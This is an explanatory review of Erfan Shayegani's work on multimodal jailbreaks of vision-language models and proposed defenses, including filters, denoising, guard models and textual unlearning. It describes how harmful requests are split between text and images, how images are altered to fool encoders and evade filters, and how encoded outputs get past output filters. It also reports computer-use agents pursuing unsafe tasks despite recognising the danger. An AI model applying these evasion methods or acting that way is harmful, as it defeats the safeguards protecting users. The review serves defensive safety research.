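# Erfan Shayegani's proposed defenses against multimodal and compositional jailbreaks

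## The attack and the argument for aligning all input types together

Erfan Shayegani is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Riverside, who studies the safety of AI models that take images as well as text. His advisers are Yue Dong, who works on natural language processing, and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh, who works on computer security. According to Danelski (2026), in *AI consortium names UCR doctoral student as a 'rising star'*, the engineering consortium MLCommons named him one of its 39 Rising Stars for 2026.

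Shayegani is best known for an attack that jailbreaks language models, which means getting harmful answers from models trained to refuse harmful requests. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024) showed in *Jailbreak in Pieces* that a request a model refuses as text can succeed once its harmful part is moved into an image. They first presented the work in 2023, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, published it the next year.

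With various co-authors, Shayegani has also proposed or tested defenses: safety training that covers text and images together, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, unlearning harmful answers using text alone, and training on attacked inputs. He did not lead all of this work, so the judgments in each paper belong to its authors jointly. He describes the unlearning paper on his website as co-first-authored, and UC Riverside (2026) names Saketh Bachu ahead of him as a lead author of a study of safety across the layers of an image encoder.

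### How a vision-language model takes in an image

A vision-language model is a language model with a visual front end. A vision encoder turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that similar meanings lie close together. A projection layer converts that list into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image and the user's text as one input and writes an answer. Shayegani and colleagues write this as

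$$Y = f_\theta([H^i, H^t]), \qquad H^i = W_I \cdot I(x^i), \qquad H^t = T(x^t)$$

where $x^i$ is the image, $x^t$ the text, $I$ the vision encoder, $W_I$ the projection layer, $T$ the text encoder, $f_\theta$ the language model and $Y$ the answer.

Developers often use a ready-made public encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and leave it unchanged while they train the projection layer and sometimes the language model. An attacker can therefore download the same encoder and study it. The language model receives only the encoder's output, not the pixels, so it cannot distinguish two images with the same embedding, however different they look to a person.

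### Splitting a request in two

*Jailbreak in Pieces* describes a compositional jailbreak, an attack whose parts each look harmless or go unnoticed and do harm only in combination. The text asks a general question about an image, and the image supplies the subject. A model that would refuse the same request written entirely in text answers it in this form.

An openly harmful picture would set off the image filters that some services run, so the authors altered harmless-looking images until their embeddings were close to those of harmful ones. This required a copy of the encoder but no access to the language model.

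Splitting a harmful request between text and an image calls for a different remedy than hiding the harmful content in an altered image. Shayegani and coauthors report that the plain, unaltered pictures also reliably jailbroke the models, even for some abstract subjects that the altered images failed to convey. The basic weakness is that refusals learned from text did not extend to images; the alteration only helps the picture get past a filter. Cleaning up altered images would leave that weakness in place, and plain pictures would need another defense.

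The authors ran the main experiment on two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, whose language models had 13 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took eight categories from OpenAI's list of prohibited content: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and more severe forms of the first three. For each category, they paired eight altered images with two text prompts and ran each pairing 25 times on each model, for a total of 6,400 queries. Three people judged the answers without seeing the inputs, and their agreement was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). The authors call these judges volunteers in the main text but write in an appendix that they did all the labeling themselves. An attack counted as successful if the answer delivered the harmful content, with or without a warning, but not if it only described the subject.

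The strongest variant altered an image to imitate a picture containing both objects and written words. Its average attack success rate was 87.0% on LLaVA, ranging from 74% for self-harm to 98% for hate, and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Altering an image to match the embedding of a text almost never worked (under 1% on both models). CLIP places texts and images in separate regions of its embedding space, and the authors suspect that an image pushed toward the text region no longer resembles anything the model can use. They also warn against reading the lower figure for LLaMA-Adapter V2 as a sign of safety, since that model was worse at understanding images.

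These are historical results on small open models, and each rests on a smaller sample than the total of 6,400 suggests. If the four variants shared the images equally, each category's figure for a variant comes from 100 attempts using only two images. The attack did not work reliably on Microsoft's Bing or Google's Bard, the commercial chatbots of the time. The researchers did not have these chatbots' encoders, and the chatbots also checked images and answers. Danelski (2024), in the university press release *UCR outs security flaw in AI query models*, described the attack as bypassing safeguards in models like ChatGPT, which is more than the experiments support. In the same release, Dong explained that the group published the work because it was "acting as attackers to ring the bell" so that others could build defenses.

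The percentages are dated, but the gap they showed persists. In a pilot experiment in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave safe answers 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm and 53.3% when the image did. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) also finds a gap of this kind in widely used models.

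### The coverage argument

Shayegani attributes the gap to safety training that covers too little of what a model can now take in. He and seven colleagues from Riverside argued this in August 2024 in a tutorial at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language processing. The introduction (Fu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024, in *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks*) has a diagram of the idea, and the slides on multimodal attacks state it explicitly.

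Every possible input to a model can be treated as a point in a space. Some region of that space holds the inputs that would draw out harmful answers, and safety training teaches the model to refuse across part of that region. A model that also accepts images has a much larger input space, and Shayegani argues in his slides that the harmful region grows with it. Safety training still uses text datasets and adjusts only the language model, so the area it covers stays the same size and the newly added harmful inputs fall outside it. The argument does not depend on anything specific to images, and the same slides list other languages and text encodings among the capabilities that a language model picks up in pretraining.

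This picture is only illustrative, since nobody has measured either region. It also rests on the empirical assumption that a model which learns to refuse a subject in words will not refuse the same subject in an image. The results on LLaVA fit this assumption well. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), which credits *Jailbreak in Pieces* with the first demonstration of the gap, draws on several later studies to conclude that safety work on one input type does not automatically carry over to another. A model that still answers safely in 53.3% of the cases where the image carries the harm has some protection there, but that figure alone cannot show whether the protection carried over from text or came from some safety training with images.

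### A call for whole-model alignment, with two doubts

If the coverage argument is right, the natural remedy is cross-modality safety alignment, Shayegani's term for safe behavior that holds whichever input type, or mix of types, carries the harmful content. In the closing discussion of *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani and colleagues write that developers must think of alignment "in terms of the full model", not just its text side. They did not build or test such a model in that paper. They also raised two doubts about the proposal that have stayed relevant to everything the group tried afterwards.

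One open question is whether it would be enough to align each input type separately, which is easier than aligning them together. A model trained separately to refuse harmful text and harmful images could still accept a text and image that are harmful only in combination. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* distinguishes this case from one in which safe text accompanies an unsafe image. The attack in *Jailbreak in Pieces* belongs mostly to the second case, because the image's embedding already represents a forbidden subject. Its experiments therefore don't settle whether separate alignment is enough, and the paper leaves that question for further study. Separate alignment also affects ordinary users, since a model that rejects every photograph of a weapon cannot answer a legitimate historical question about one.

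The other doubt is whether aligning the whole model would be enough. The authors write that even if developers train on text and images together, the input space may be so large that attackers keep finding inputs that work. In their own attack, one altered image worked with many text prompts, and one prompt worked with many images, so an attacker with a hundred of each has ten thousand combinations to try. Safety training can include only a sample of these. Its success therefore depends on how far the model generalizes from that sample, and the argument for aligning all input types together began with a failure to generalize.

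### The limit that Wolf and colleagues proved

A theorem about text-only models makes the second doubt more precise. In *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) list imperfect alignment among the causes of jailbreaks. They rely on *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), for this claim.

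Wolf and colleagues score sentences from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness. They then treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two components,

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

where $\mathbb{P}_-$ behaves badly, $\mathbb{P}_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. In this framework a well-aligned model is one with a small $\alpha$. But a prompt changes the weights. Text that is more typical of the bad component acts as evidence for it, and each further sentence of such text shifts the mixture toward $\mathbb{P}_-$. The theorem says that if $\alpha$ is above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, where $\gamma$ is a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds and $\epsilon$ is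 as small as one likes. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how easily the components can be told apart by a sentence of their output. Because the first term depends on the logarithm of $\frac{1}{\alpha}$, cutting the weight of the bad component from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles that term. For a safety-trained version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ at about three sentences. They had to use specially fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the bad component because nobody can extract it from a real model.

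The theorem assumes that the model splits into two components that remain distinguishable as the text grows longer, and that the bad component keeps some weight and behaves badly after every prompt. It also assumes that the attacker has room for a prompt of the required length and that the model's weights stay fixed. Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how well real models fit these assumptions. In their survey, Shayegani and colleagues state the result more strongly than the theorem does. They write that a prompt always exists that produces undesirable content with probability 1, but the proof bounds an average score.

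Under the theorem's assumptions, reducing bad behavior without eliminating it gives no guarantee against every prompt. This applies to whole-model alignment and textual unlearning whenever either leaves some probability of harmful answers. Safety training still helps, because a smaller $\alpha$ forces the attacker to write a longer prompt. The theorem does not cover a separate filter that blocks finished answers.

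### Adaptive attackers and the two places to put a defense

Security researchers have a practical reason to distrust new defenses. The survey reports that in older machine-learning systems, one defense after another proved of limited use against new attacks that adapted to it. An adaptive attacker knows which defense is in place and changes the attack to suit. A lower success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore little evidence that a defense will work against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker in *Jailbreak in Pieces* already has partial knowledge of the target, namely the encoder. The paper gives that attacker knowledge of a defense in only one small test, against embedding-based filters, which block inputs that are too close to listed forbidden concepts.

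The ACL tutorial sorts defenses by when they act. Training-time defenses change the model through alignment with human feedback, unlearning or adversarial training (training on attacked inputs paired with the desired answers). Run-time defenses check or modify the model's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. Judging by the introduction pages of the slides, Shayegani presented the part on multimodal attacks, and Al Mamun, a fellow doctoral student at Riverside, presented the part on defenses. Al Mamun's worked examples all come from text-only models. Few defenses for multimodal models existed to show. In the 2023 survey, the group had found no established defense designed for them and could only suggest borrowing input filters, output filters and adversarial training from older work.

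## Filters and other run-time safeguards

The text half of a split request contains nothing that filters borrowed from text-only models can detect. Al Mamun's tutorial slides present two such filters. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Attack strings from optimization software usually look like gibberish, and in the slides' example the filter let through at most 1% of them, though it also rejected many normal instructions. Erase-and-check deletes pieces of a prompt and tests whether any remainder is harmful. But the text in *Jailbreak in Pieces* is a fluent, general question, and deleting words from it reveals nothing harmful. Shayegani and colleagues therefore looked for a defense that examines the image.

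### How an embedding-based filter works

Their first candidate was an embedding-based filter like the one in Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. That filter works in three steps:

1. It runs the finished image through CLIP to get an embedding.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and the embedding of each concept on a fixed list of forbidden concepts.
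3. If any similarity is above a threshold, it withholds the image.

In symbols, the filter blocks an image $x$ if

$$\max_j \cos\big(I(x), c_j\big) > \tau, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

where $I$ is the vision encoder, $c_j$ the embedding of the $j$-th forbidden concept and $\tau$ the threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

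Stable Diffusion applies the check to images it generates, whereas the developer of a vision-language model would apply it to images that users upload. The check suits this attack because a filter that uses the model's own encoder examines the same output that the language model works from, so an altered image's harmless appearance does not help the attacker.

The weak point of Stable Diffusion's filter is its list of forbidden concepts. Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered the filter in 2022 and recovered 17 concepts, which Shayegani and colleagues reprint. Almost all of them concern nudity or sex. A picture of a bomb would pass because the list contains nothing close to it.

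### The threshold problem

The authors tested how such a filter would handle their own attack, using altered images that stood for a scene of drug use. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for ten drug-related phrases that a safety filter might list, such as "narcotics" and "drug paraphernalia", and computed how similar the images were to each phrase. They did this for the three variants of the attack that imitate a picture, whether of written words, objects or both.

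All thirty similarities fell between 0.16 and 0.22. The table gives the highest value for each variant, the highest value after the attack was adjusted to the filter, and the similarity to an exact description of the hidden scene.

| Picture that the altered image imitates | Highest similarity to the ten phrases | Highest after adjustment | Similarity to an exact description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written words | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
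| Objects | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

A threshold of 0.21, which Shayegani and coauthors based on Rando's work, catches the attack image with both words and objects. The one with only words is right at the threshold, and the one with only objects gets through. The researchers expect such a low threshold to block many harmless medical images. Raising it to 0.29 would let those through but miss every attack image. An exact description of the scene would catch the attack at a much safer threshold, but the defender would have to guess the scene in advance.

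The filter's task is hard partly because the similarity scores are all low and close together. CLIP places text and image embeddings in separate regions, so even an accurate caption scores only about 0.3. An image with many details also scores low against a short phrase that names just one of them. The filter has to separate harmful from harmless images by differences of a few hundredths.

The example covers one subject and one list of phrases. The authors did not test the filter on innocent images, so their warning about false alarms rests on their reasoning and on Rando's earlier findings.

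### When the attacker knows about the filter

The attack was then adjusted for an attacker who expects such a filter but does not have its list. The similarities to the ten phrases fell by at most 0.03, but the original values were so close to the threshold that the number reaching 0.21 dropped from eight of the thirty to two.

The adjustment also made the images less effective. On drug-related prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the original attack worked an average of 87.6% of the time on LLaVA and 68.0% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. With the adjustment, those averages dropped to 66.8% and 55.7%. The drop is best read as the effectiveness an attacker gives up to evade a filter, since these figures don't measure how many images a working filter would have stopped.

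Shayegani and colleagues consider the remaining success rates very serious by computer security standards. An attacker can usually try again, and if attempts were independent, an attack with a 66.8% success rate would work at least once in two tries about 89% of the time.

Their main objection is that a filter of this kind must list every unsafe area of a huge embedding space, and even images of a single subject, such as weapons, often do not cluster together. This is the same coverage argument made about safety training, applied to a list of concepts instead of a training set. A defender could list the embeddings of forbidden pictures as well as phrases, and the altered images would match those much more closely, but only for pictures that resemble ones the defender had thought to include.

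### Denoising and output monitoring

Shayegani and his co-authors were more hopeful about two other safeguards, cleaning images before the model receives them and checking the model's answers before the user sees them. They wrote that these seemed easier to build and more effective "against our specific attack".

Shayegani and his coauthors cited a method that uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise. The defender adds random noise to the uploaded image to mask small alterations, and the diffusion model then reconstructs a natural-looking picture. An altered image depends on finely tuned pixel values, so there is good reason to expect this process to disrupt it, though the paper gives no measurements. Denoising does not stop a plain picture of a forbidden object, which jailbroke the models just as reliably, so it would have to work alongside a filter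 that recognizes such pictures.

Shayegani and his colleagues based their case for checking answers partly on evidence from Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. When they uploaded openly harmful pictures in 2023, both chatbots refused to continue. The altered images got past the image filters, but the chatbots often misread them and talked about something unrelated, such as a donut on a table. Shayegani's team also cited research by Gelei Deng and colleagues, who had found that both services monitored answers as the language model produced them and replaced unacceptable ones with stock responses.

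The observations do not show that output monitoring stopped the attacks on Bing and Bard. Shayegani and his coauthors had tuned their images to CLIP and did not know which vision encoders the two chatbots used. If a chatbot sees only a donut in the image, it never starts on a harmful answer and the output monitor has nothing to stop, so the same attack might have failed without a monitor. They acknowledge that the encoders were unknown and write that without access to the encoder their attack becomes nearly random.

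The other reason *Jailbreak in Pieces* gives for favoring output checks is that its attack manipulates only the input. Attackers with full access to a model can optimize an image to produce an answer worded to get past a monitor. The attacker in the paper could not do this, having access only to the encoder. But that attacker still writes the text prompt, and the paper notes that other researchers had evaded output filters by asking a model to change the format of its answer, though it does not explore this itself. Its favorable view of output checks therefore applies to the attack as tested, and may not hold if the attack is modestly extended.

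### The case against complete output filtering

In their 2023 survey, Shayegani and colleagues were much less favorable to filtering in general. They called it a somewhat limited defense that can block harmless requests and miss subtle attacks. They also reported David Glukhov and colleagues' argument that it is impossible to censor a model's output completely.

The argument is that if a model can follow an instruction to encode its answer and the user can decode it, a filter may pass the encoded text even though the decoded text is impermissible. A filter can learn to recognize particular encodings, but a capable model can follow instructions for new ones. The more capable the model is compared with its filter, the more opportunities there are to evade the filter this way.

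This claim concerns what filters can guarantee, so a filter could still stop most attacks in practice. The claim also assumes that the model will use the encoding, which safety training may prevent. For multimodal models, the survey recommended combining several defenses and continuing to monitor them, since none is foolproof.

### Image denoising under adaptive attack

Researchers have since tested denoising much more rigorously, mostly on image classifiers, which only name what is in a picture. In *DiffBreak*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu examined the family of methods that Shayegani's group had cited. Attacks that properly accounted for the denoising reduced accuracy on attacked images to nearly zero. Earlier evaluations had made the defenses look better partly because they computed the attacks incorrectly. They had also judged each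 attacked image by a single random cleaning, although a real attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. A majority vote over several cleaned copies helped against some attacks, but a stronger attack defeated that too.

Newer methods may do better. *TARO* (2026) applied the *DiffBreak* attack to a standard set of very small images. Two conventional denoising methods got 0.0% of the attacked images right, while two newer ones got 85.4% and 90.1%. The paper proposes the method that scored 90.1%, so an independent attempt to break it would be more informative.

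Results for vision-language models are also more encouraging, but few of them concern jailbreaks. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) tested a denoiser called DiffCAP on image captioning and question answering, including against attacks that took the denoiser into account. Under these adaptive attacks, scores were 1.7 to 15.2 points below those of the undefended model on clean images. The largest drop was on questions about text in photographs, where LLaVA's accuracy fell from 36.9% to 21.7%. Most of that loss came from the denoising itself, which lowered accuracy to 25.1% even on clean photographs.

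The denoiser lowers accuracy for ordinary users, by an amount that depends heavily on how developers install it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that shrinking images to the denoiser's usual size lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, while running a similar version at full size lowered it by 4.0 points.

Lin and colleagues also placed denoisers in front of an AI agent that chose products on a shopping page, while attackers altered a photograph to make the agent choose the wrong product. With the denoiser, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of the attacked pages. It did so on at most 40.0% with simpler treatments, such as mild JPEG compression, that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the denoiser did. The attackers in this comparison did not know about the defense, and attacks adapted to a defense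 can be much more successful. In an earlier experiment that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but adapting the attack to the compression raised it to 53.3%.

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested denoising on altered images that provoke toxic text, which is closer to the problem Shayegani's group had in mind. Denoising consistently outperformed JailGuard, a competing defense, at reducing the attacks' success. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that no published adaptive attack has yet broken CoDefend, a denoising defense for multimodal models. That is weak evidence of robustness until someone seriously tries to break CoDefend, given what happened to the classifier defenses.

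### Detectors and guard models

Detectors are separate models that label an input or an answer as safe or unsafe. The most thorough recent test of them was on text-only systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

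Four of the 12 were detectors for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material a model will process. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which many real attackers cannot. However, people in a red-teaming competition also beat the detectors hundreds of times.

Many of the successful inputs contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would have blocked a lot of harmless text. Shayegani's group had faced the same trade-off with the threshold of 0.21. Stacking several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a "useful—but limited" part of a larger defense, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

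There is less evidence about guard models that also read images. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) found that two of them, Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard, greatly weakened older attacks on GPT-4o. They had less effect on a stronger automated attacker, even though it had not been tuned to either guard. They would presumably have done worse against a tuned attacker.

### Prompting a model to be careful

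The easiest run-time safeguard to add is a written instruction to the model, but it has worked poorly against attackers. Nasr and colleagues tested two prompting defenses that remind a model of its intended task. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

During an internship at Microsoft, Shayegani led *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026), a study of computer-use agents. These are AI systems that operate a desktop computer for a user. The study measured their "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a task even when it is unsafe, impossible or senseless in context. It involved no attacker, so its results are weak evidence of how well prompting would stop a jailbreak.

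Shayegani and his colleagues tested nine models on 90 tasks and found this tendency in 80.8% of cases on average. They then added instructions to consider safety and context. A stronger version, which also included instructions to pause and reflect before every step, lowered the rate from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Most other models improved less, and one small model got slightly worse. Some agents described the danger correctly and went ahead anyway. One agent warned that a file-permission setting was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then applied the insecure one.

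A third of the tasks extend the idea behind *Jailbreak in Pieces* to agents. The user's instruction is harmless, but the agent later encounters something harmful, such as a threatening message in a file that it has to copy and post. A filter on the user's instruction cannot catch this. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that safeguards must monitor the agent's whole sequence of observations and actions. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, a later benchmark of 300 tasks with harmless instructions, suggests that existing safeguards do not do this well. Most agents caused the harmful outcome more than 90% of the time, and their defenses rarely activated again once a task was under way.

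## Unlearning harmful answers from text alone

A filter does not change the model behind it, so an attacker who gets past the filter still gets an answer. In *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and six colleagues at Riverside (2024) tried to change the model itself through textual unlearning. This is further training on text alone that makes harmful answers less likely while keeping normal behavior close to the original model's.

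### Why text might be enough

In a vision-language model, the language model writes every answer. If it becomes unlikely to write harmful ones, the form of the request, whether text, image or both, should matter little. The researchers therefore trained only the language model and froze the vision encoder and projection layer.

Text is also much easier to collect. Safety training on images needs a new dataset, and audio or video would each need another. Even then, the examples would include few of the possible combinations of inputs.

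But a model component does not necessarily process all its inputs the same way. *Unraveling Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an image shifts the model's internal representations away from those of text-only inputs, and that safety learned from text does not transfer successfully to the shifted representations. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether textual unlearning carries over to images.

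The method came from Yuanshun Yao and colleagues' 2023 work on text-only models. Al Mamun's tutorial slides give their results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The original model gave harmful answers to 51.5% of harmful prompts it had not seen in training. A fine-tuned version did so for 52.5%, and models trained with two versions of unlearning did so for 1% and 3%.

### The three losses

Each harmful prompt $x^h$ comes with a harmful answer $y^h$ and a refusal $y^r$, such as "I cannot assist with this". The usual training loss for language models measures how improbable an answer is:

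$$\ell(x,y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is small when the model is likely to write that answer. Chakraborty and colleagues combine three terms:

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \ell(x^h,y^h), \qquad L_{\text{refuse}} = \ell(x^h,y^r), \qquad L_{\text{normal}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(F_0(x^n)\,\|\,F_t(x^n)\big)$$

Training raises the first term, which pushes the model away from the harmful answer, and lowers the second, which pulls it toward the refusal. The third compares the original model $F_0$ with the current one $F_t$ on a normal prompt $x^n$. The KL divergence is zero when both give every possible next token the same probability, so lowering this term keeps normal behavior near the original. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 1, one update of the language model's parameters $\sigma$ is

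$$\sigma_{t+1} = \sigma_t - \lambda\left[-0.5\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}} + \nabla L_{\text{refuse}} + \nabla L_{\text{normal}}\right]$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size. A gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest. Each step moves down the gradients of the second and third terms and, at half strength, up the gradient of the first. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times with batches of two examples. To save memory they trained small add-on matrices inside the language model and left its original weights alone.

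The first term would be risky by itself. $L_{\text{harm}}$ grows without limit as the probability of the harmful answer approaches zero, so the term has no built-in stopping point. The other two terms train the model to write something else in place of the harmful answer and to keep its ordinary language intact.

### Recovering from a harmful start

A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far. A harmful opening therefore makes a harmful continuation more likely, and the added harmful text increases that likelihood further. Chakraborty and colleagues call this context contamination. They argue that it is why a model with supervised safety fine-tuning, which trains on harmful prompts paired with refusals, tends to stay jailbroken once an attack makes it begin a harmful answer.

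Unlearning could behave differently from fine-tuning because of its loss terms. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the refusal from its first word onward, but doesn't train the model on what to do halfway through a harmful answer. $L_{\text{harm}}$ covers every token of the harmful answer, given the harmful tokens before it. Raising this loss makes the next harmful token less likely in the middle of an answer as well as at the start, so the model may abandon a harmful answer it has already begun.

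Chakraborty and colleagues also hypothesize that training a model toward one fixed refusal may require such an abrupt change that the model memorizes the training prompts instead of generalizing. Training it to move away from a harmful answer is less restrictive, and they think this makes refusal easier to learn.

Their evidence for recovery is a few sample answers. In one, the fine-tuned model named drug-related objects in a picture and then explained how to make them, while the unlearned model began its sentence similarly but ended it with a refusal. They did not report a stronger test, which would force both models to begin with harmful words and count how often each recovers.

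### The experiment

The researchers used LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, each with a 7-billion-parameter language model. For textual unlearning, they took harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a text dataset, and normal ones from TruthfulQA, which contains questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

They compared this with three methods that trained on images and text together. One unlearning method and one fine-tuning method used FigStep, a small collection of images that show harmful requests as written words. The third method, also fine-tuning, used JailbreakV, a much more varied collection of attacks from eight sources. All three took their normal examples from VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs.

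Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored the answers, as did a simpler check that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. Three volunteers also rated a sample of LLaVA-1.5's answers without knowing which version had produced each one. The table gives attack success rates on inputs from *Jailbreak in Pieces*, which none of the methods used for training.

| Method and harmful training data | LLaVA-1.5, Llama Guard | LLaVA-1.5, refusal phrases | LLaVA-1.5, human raters | LLaVA-1.6, Llama Guard | Training hours, LLaVA-1.5 |
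|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.69% | 90.97% | 92.00% | 54.86% | – |
| Textual unlearning, PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.52% | 7.97% | 7.69% | 2.08% | 2.21 |
| Multimodal unlearning, FigStep | 28.47% | 43.75% | 16.15% | 26.84% | 14.71 |
| Multimodal fine-tuning, FigStep | 61.11% | 89.58% | 32.69% | 53.31% | 13.68 |
| Multimodal fine-tuning, JailbreakV | 7.86% | 8.33% | 19.20% | 4.85% | 14.26 |

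Textual unlearning did best according to every judge and took about a sixth of the training time. On a test subset of JailbreakV, it cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5, as judged by Llama Guard, from 37.5% to 1.79%. The human ratings are the least precise figures in the table because each volunteer rated 252 answers, only about 17 per method and test set if they were spread evenly.

How much unlearning hurt the models' answers to ordinary questions depended on the model and the test. Accuracy on questions about photographs barely changed, going from 68.17% to 68.54% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 75.65% to 75.54% on LLaVA-1.6. TruthfulQA answers were scored by a program that predicts how much people would like them, and LLaVA-1.5's average score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, while LLaVA-1.6's fell only from 1.25 to 1.20.

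Questions about photographs usually take one-word answers, so they would reveal little about damage to a model's longer writing. The preprint, *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), did not test long answers about images. The published version added such a test, LLaVA-Instruct. LLaVA-1.5's score on it fell from −0.31 to −0.48, while LLaVA-1.6's stayed at 0.96.

None of these tests paired the attack's general questions with harmless pictures, so the tests don't show how much the unlearned models had learned to recognize harmful images rather than to reject that style of question.

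### Whether images add anything

The abstract of the published paper states that unlearning with a multimodal dataset "offers no potential benefits". The experiment cannot support a claim this broad, because the two kinds of unlearning differed in more than input type. Textual unlearning used a wide range of harmful examples, while multimodal unlearning used FigStep, a small dataset that contains only images of text.

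FigStep also has no harmful answers to unlearn, so the researchers used whatever the original LLaVA-1.5 wrote in response. Their volunteers rated only 53.84% of a sample of that model's FigStep answers as harmful. Much of the multimodal version's training may therefore have moved it away from harmless text.

The results of fine-tuning on JailbreakV suggest that the variety of the training examples is the main factor. Using JailbreakV instead of the less varied FigStep lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 61.11% to 7.86%, as judged by Llama Guard, which is almost as low as with textual unlearning. Human raters found a wider gap from textual unlearning, with a rate of 19.20%, but still a large improvement. Fine-tuning can evidently generalize to a new attack when its examples are varied enough, which weakens the argument that context contamination prevents it from doing so.

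Chakraborty and colleagues accept much of this. They attribute the weaker result of multimodal unlearning to poor coverage of harms, and in a limitations section added to the published version, they warn that the narrow image datasets may bias the comparison. In the preprint, they predicted that any benefit from multimodal data would be negligible compared with the resources it requires, but they left that prediction out of the published conclusion. The experiment does support the claims that unlearning beat fine-tuning when both used FigStep and that a broad text dataset beat a narrow one with images.

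### When the text gives the harm away

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied directly in *VLSBench*. They suspected that text-only training looked so good because the tests were too easy. In many safety benchmarks, the question describes the danger in the picture, so a model can refuse without looking at the picture. They checked four benchmarks with a safety classifier, and it labeled nearly all of the same image-text pairs harmful when it saw only the text, with a difference of under one percentage point in each benchmark.

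*Jailbreak in Pieces* was not among the four, and its questions generally rely on the image to supply the subject. There is still some leak there. Chakraborty and colleagues print one sample question that sounds criminal whatever the picture shows and another that is neutral.

Hu and colleagues then built a benchmark of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text alone is harmless. The original LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters responded safely to 6.6% of them, counting both refusals and answers with a suitable warning. Text-only fine-tuning raised this to 13.99%, and a text-only unlearning method related to Chakraborty's raised it to 11.72%. Methods that trained on both images and text reached 21.26% to 35.47%. Hu and colleagues did not test Chakraborty's own method on this benchmark.

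Images clearly helped here, but text-only fine-tuning still achieved most of the improvement in Qwen2-VL, a newer and stronger vision-language model. It went from 13.77% to 67.42% with text-only fine-tuning and to 78.39% with multimodal fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues did rerun Chakraborty's method on the older benchmarks, and the results cast doubt on how well it preserves a model's abilities. The unlearned LLaVA-1.5 was safe at least 90% of the time on every test, but its score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, dropped from 29.82 to 0, and it scored zero on both parts of MME, another ability test. Hu and colleagues found that its output had become repetitive. Raising $L_{\text{harm}}$ too far could cause this kind of damage, but Chakraborty and colleagues saw nothing like it in their own models, so the outcome may depend heavily on training details.

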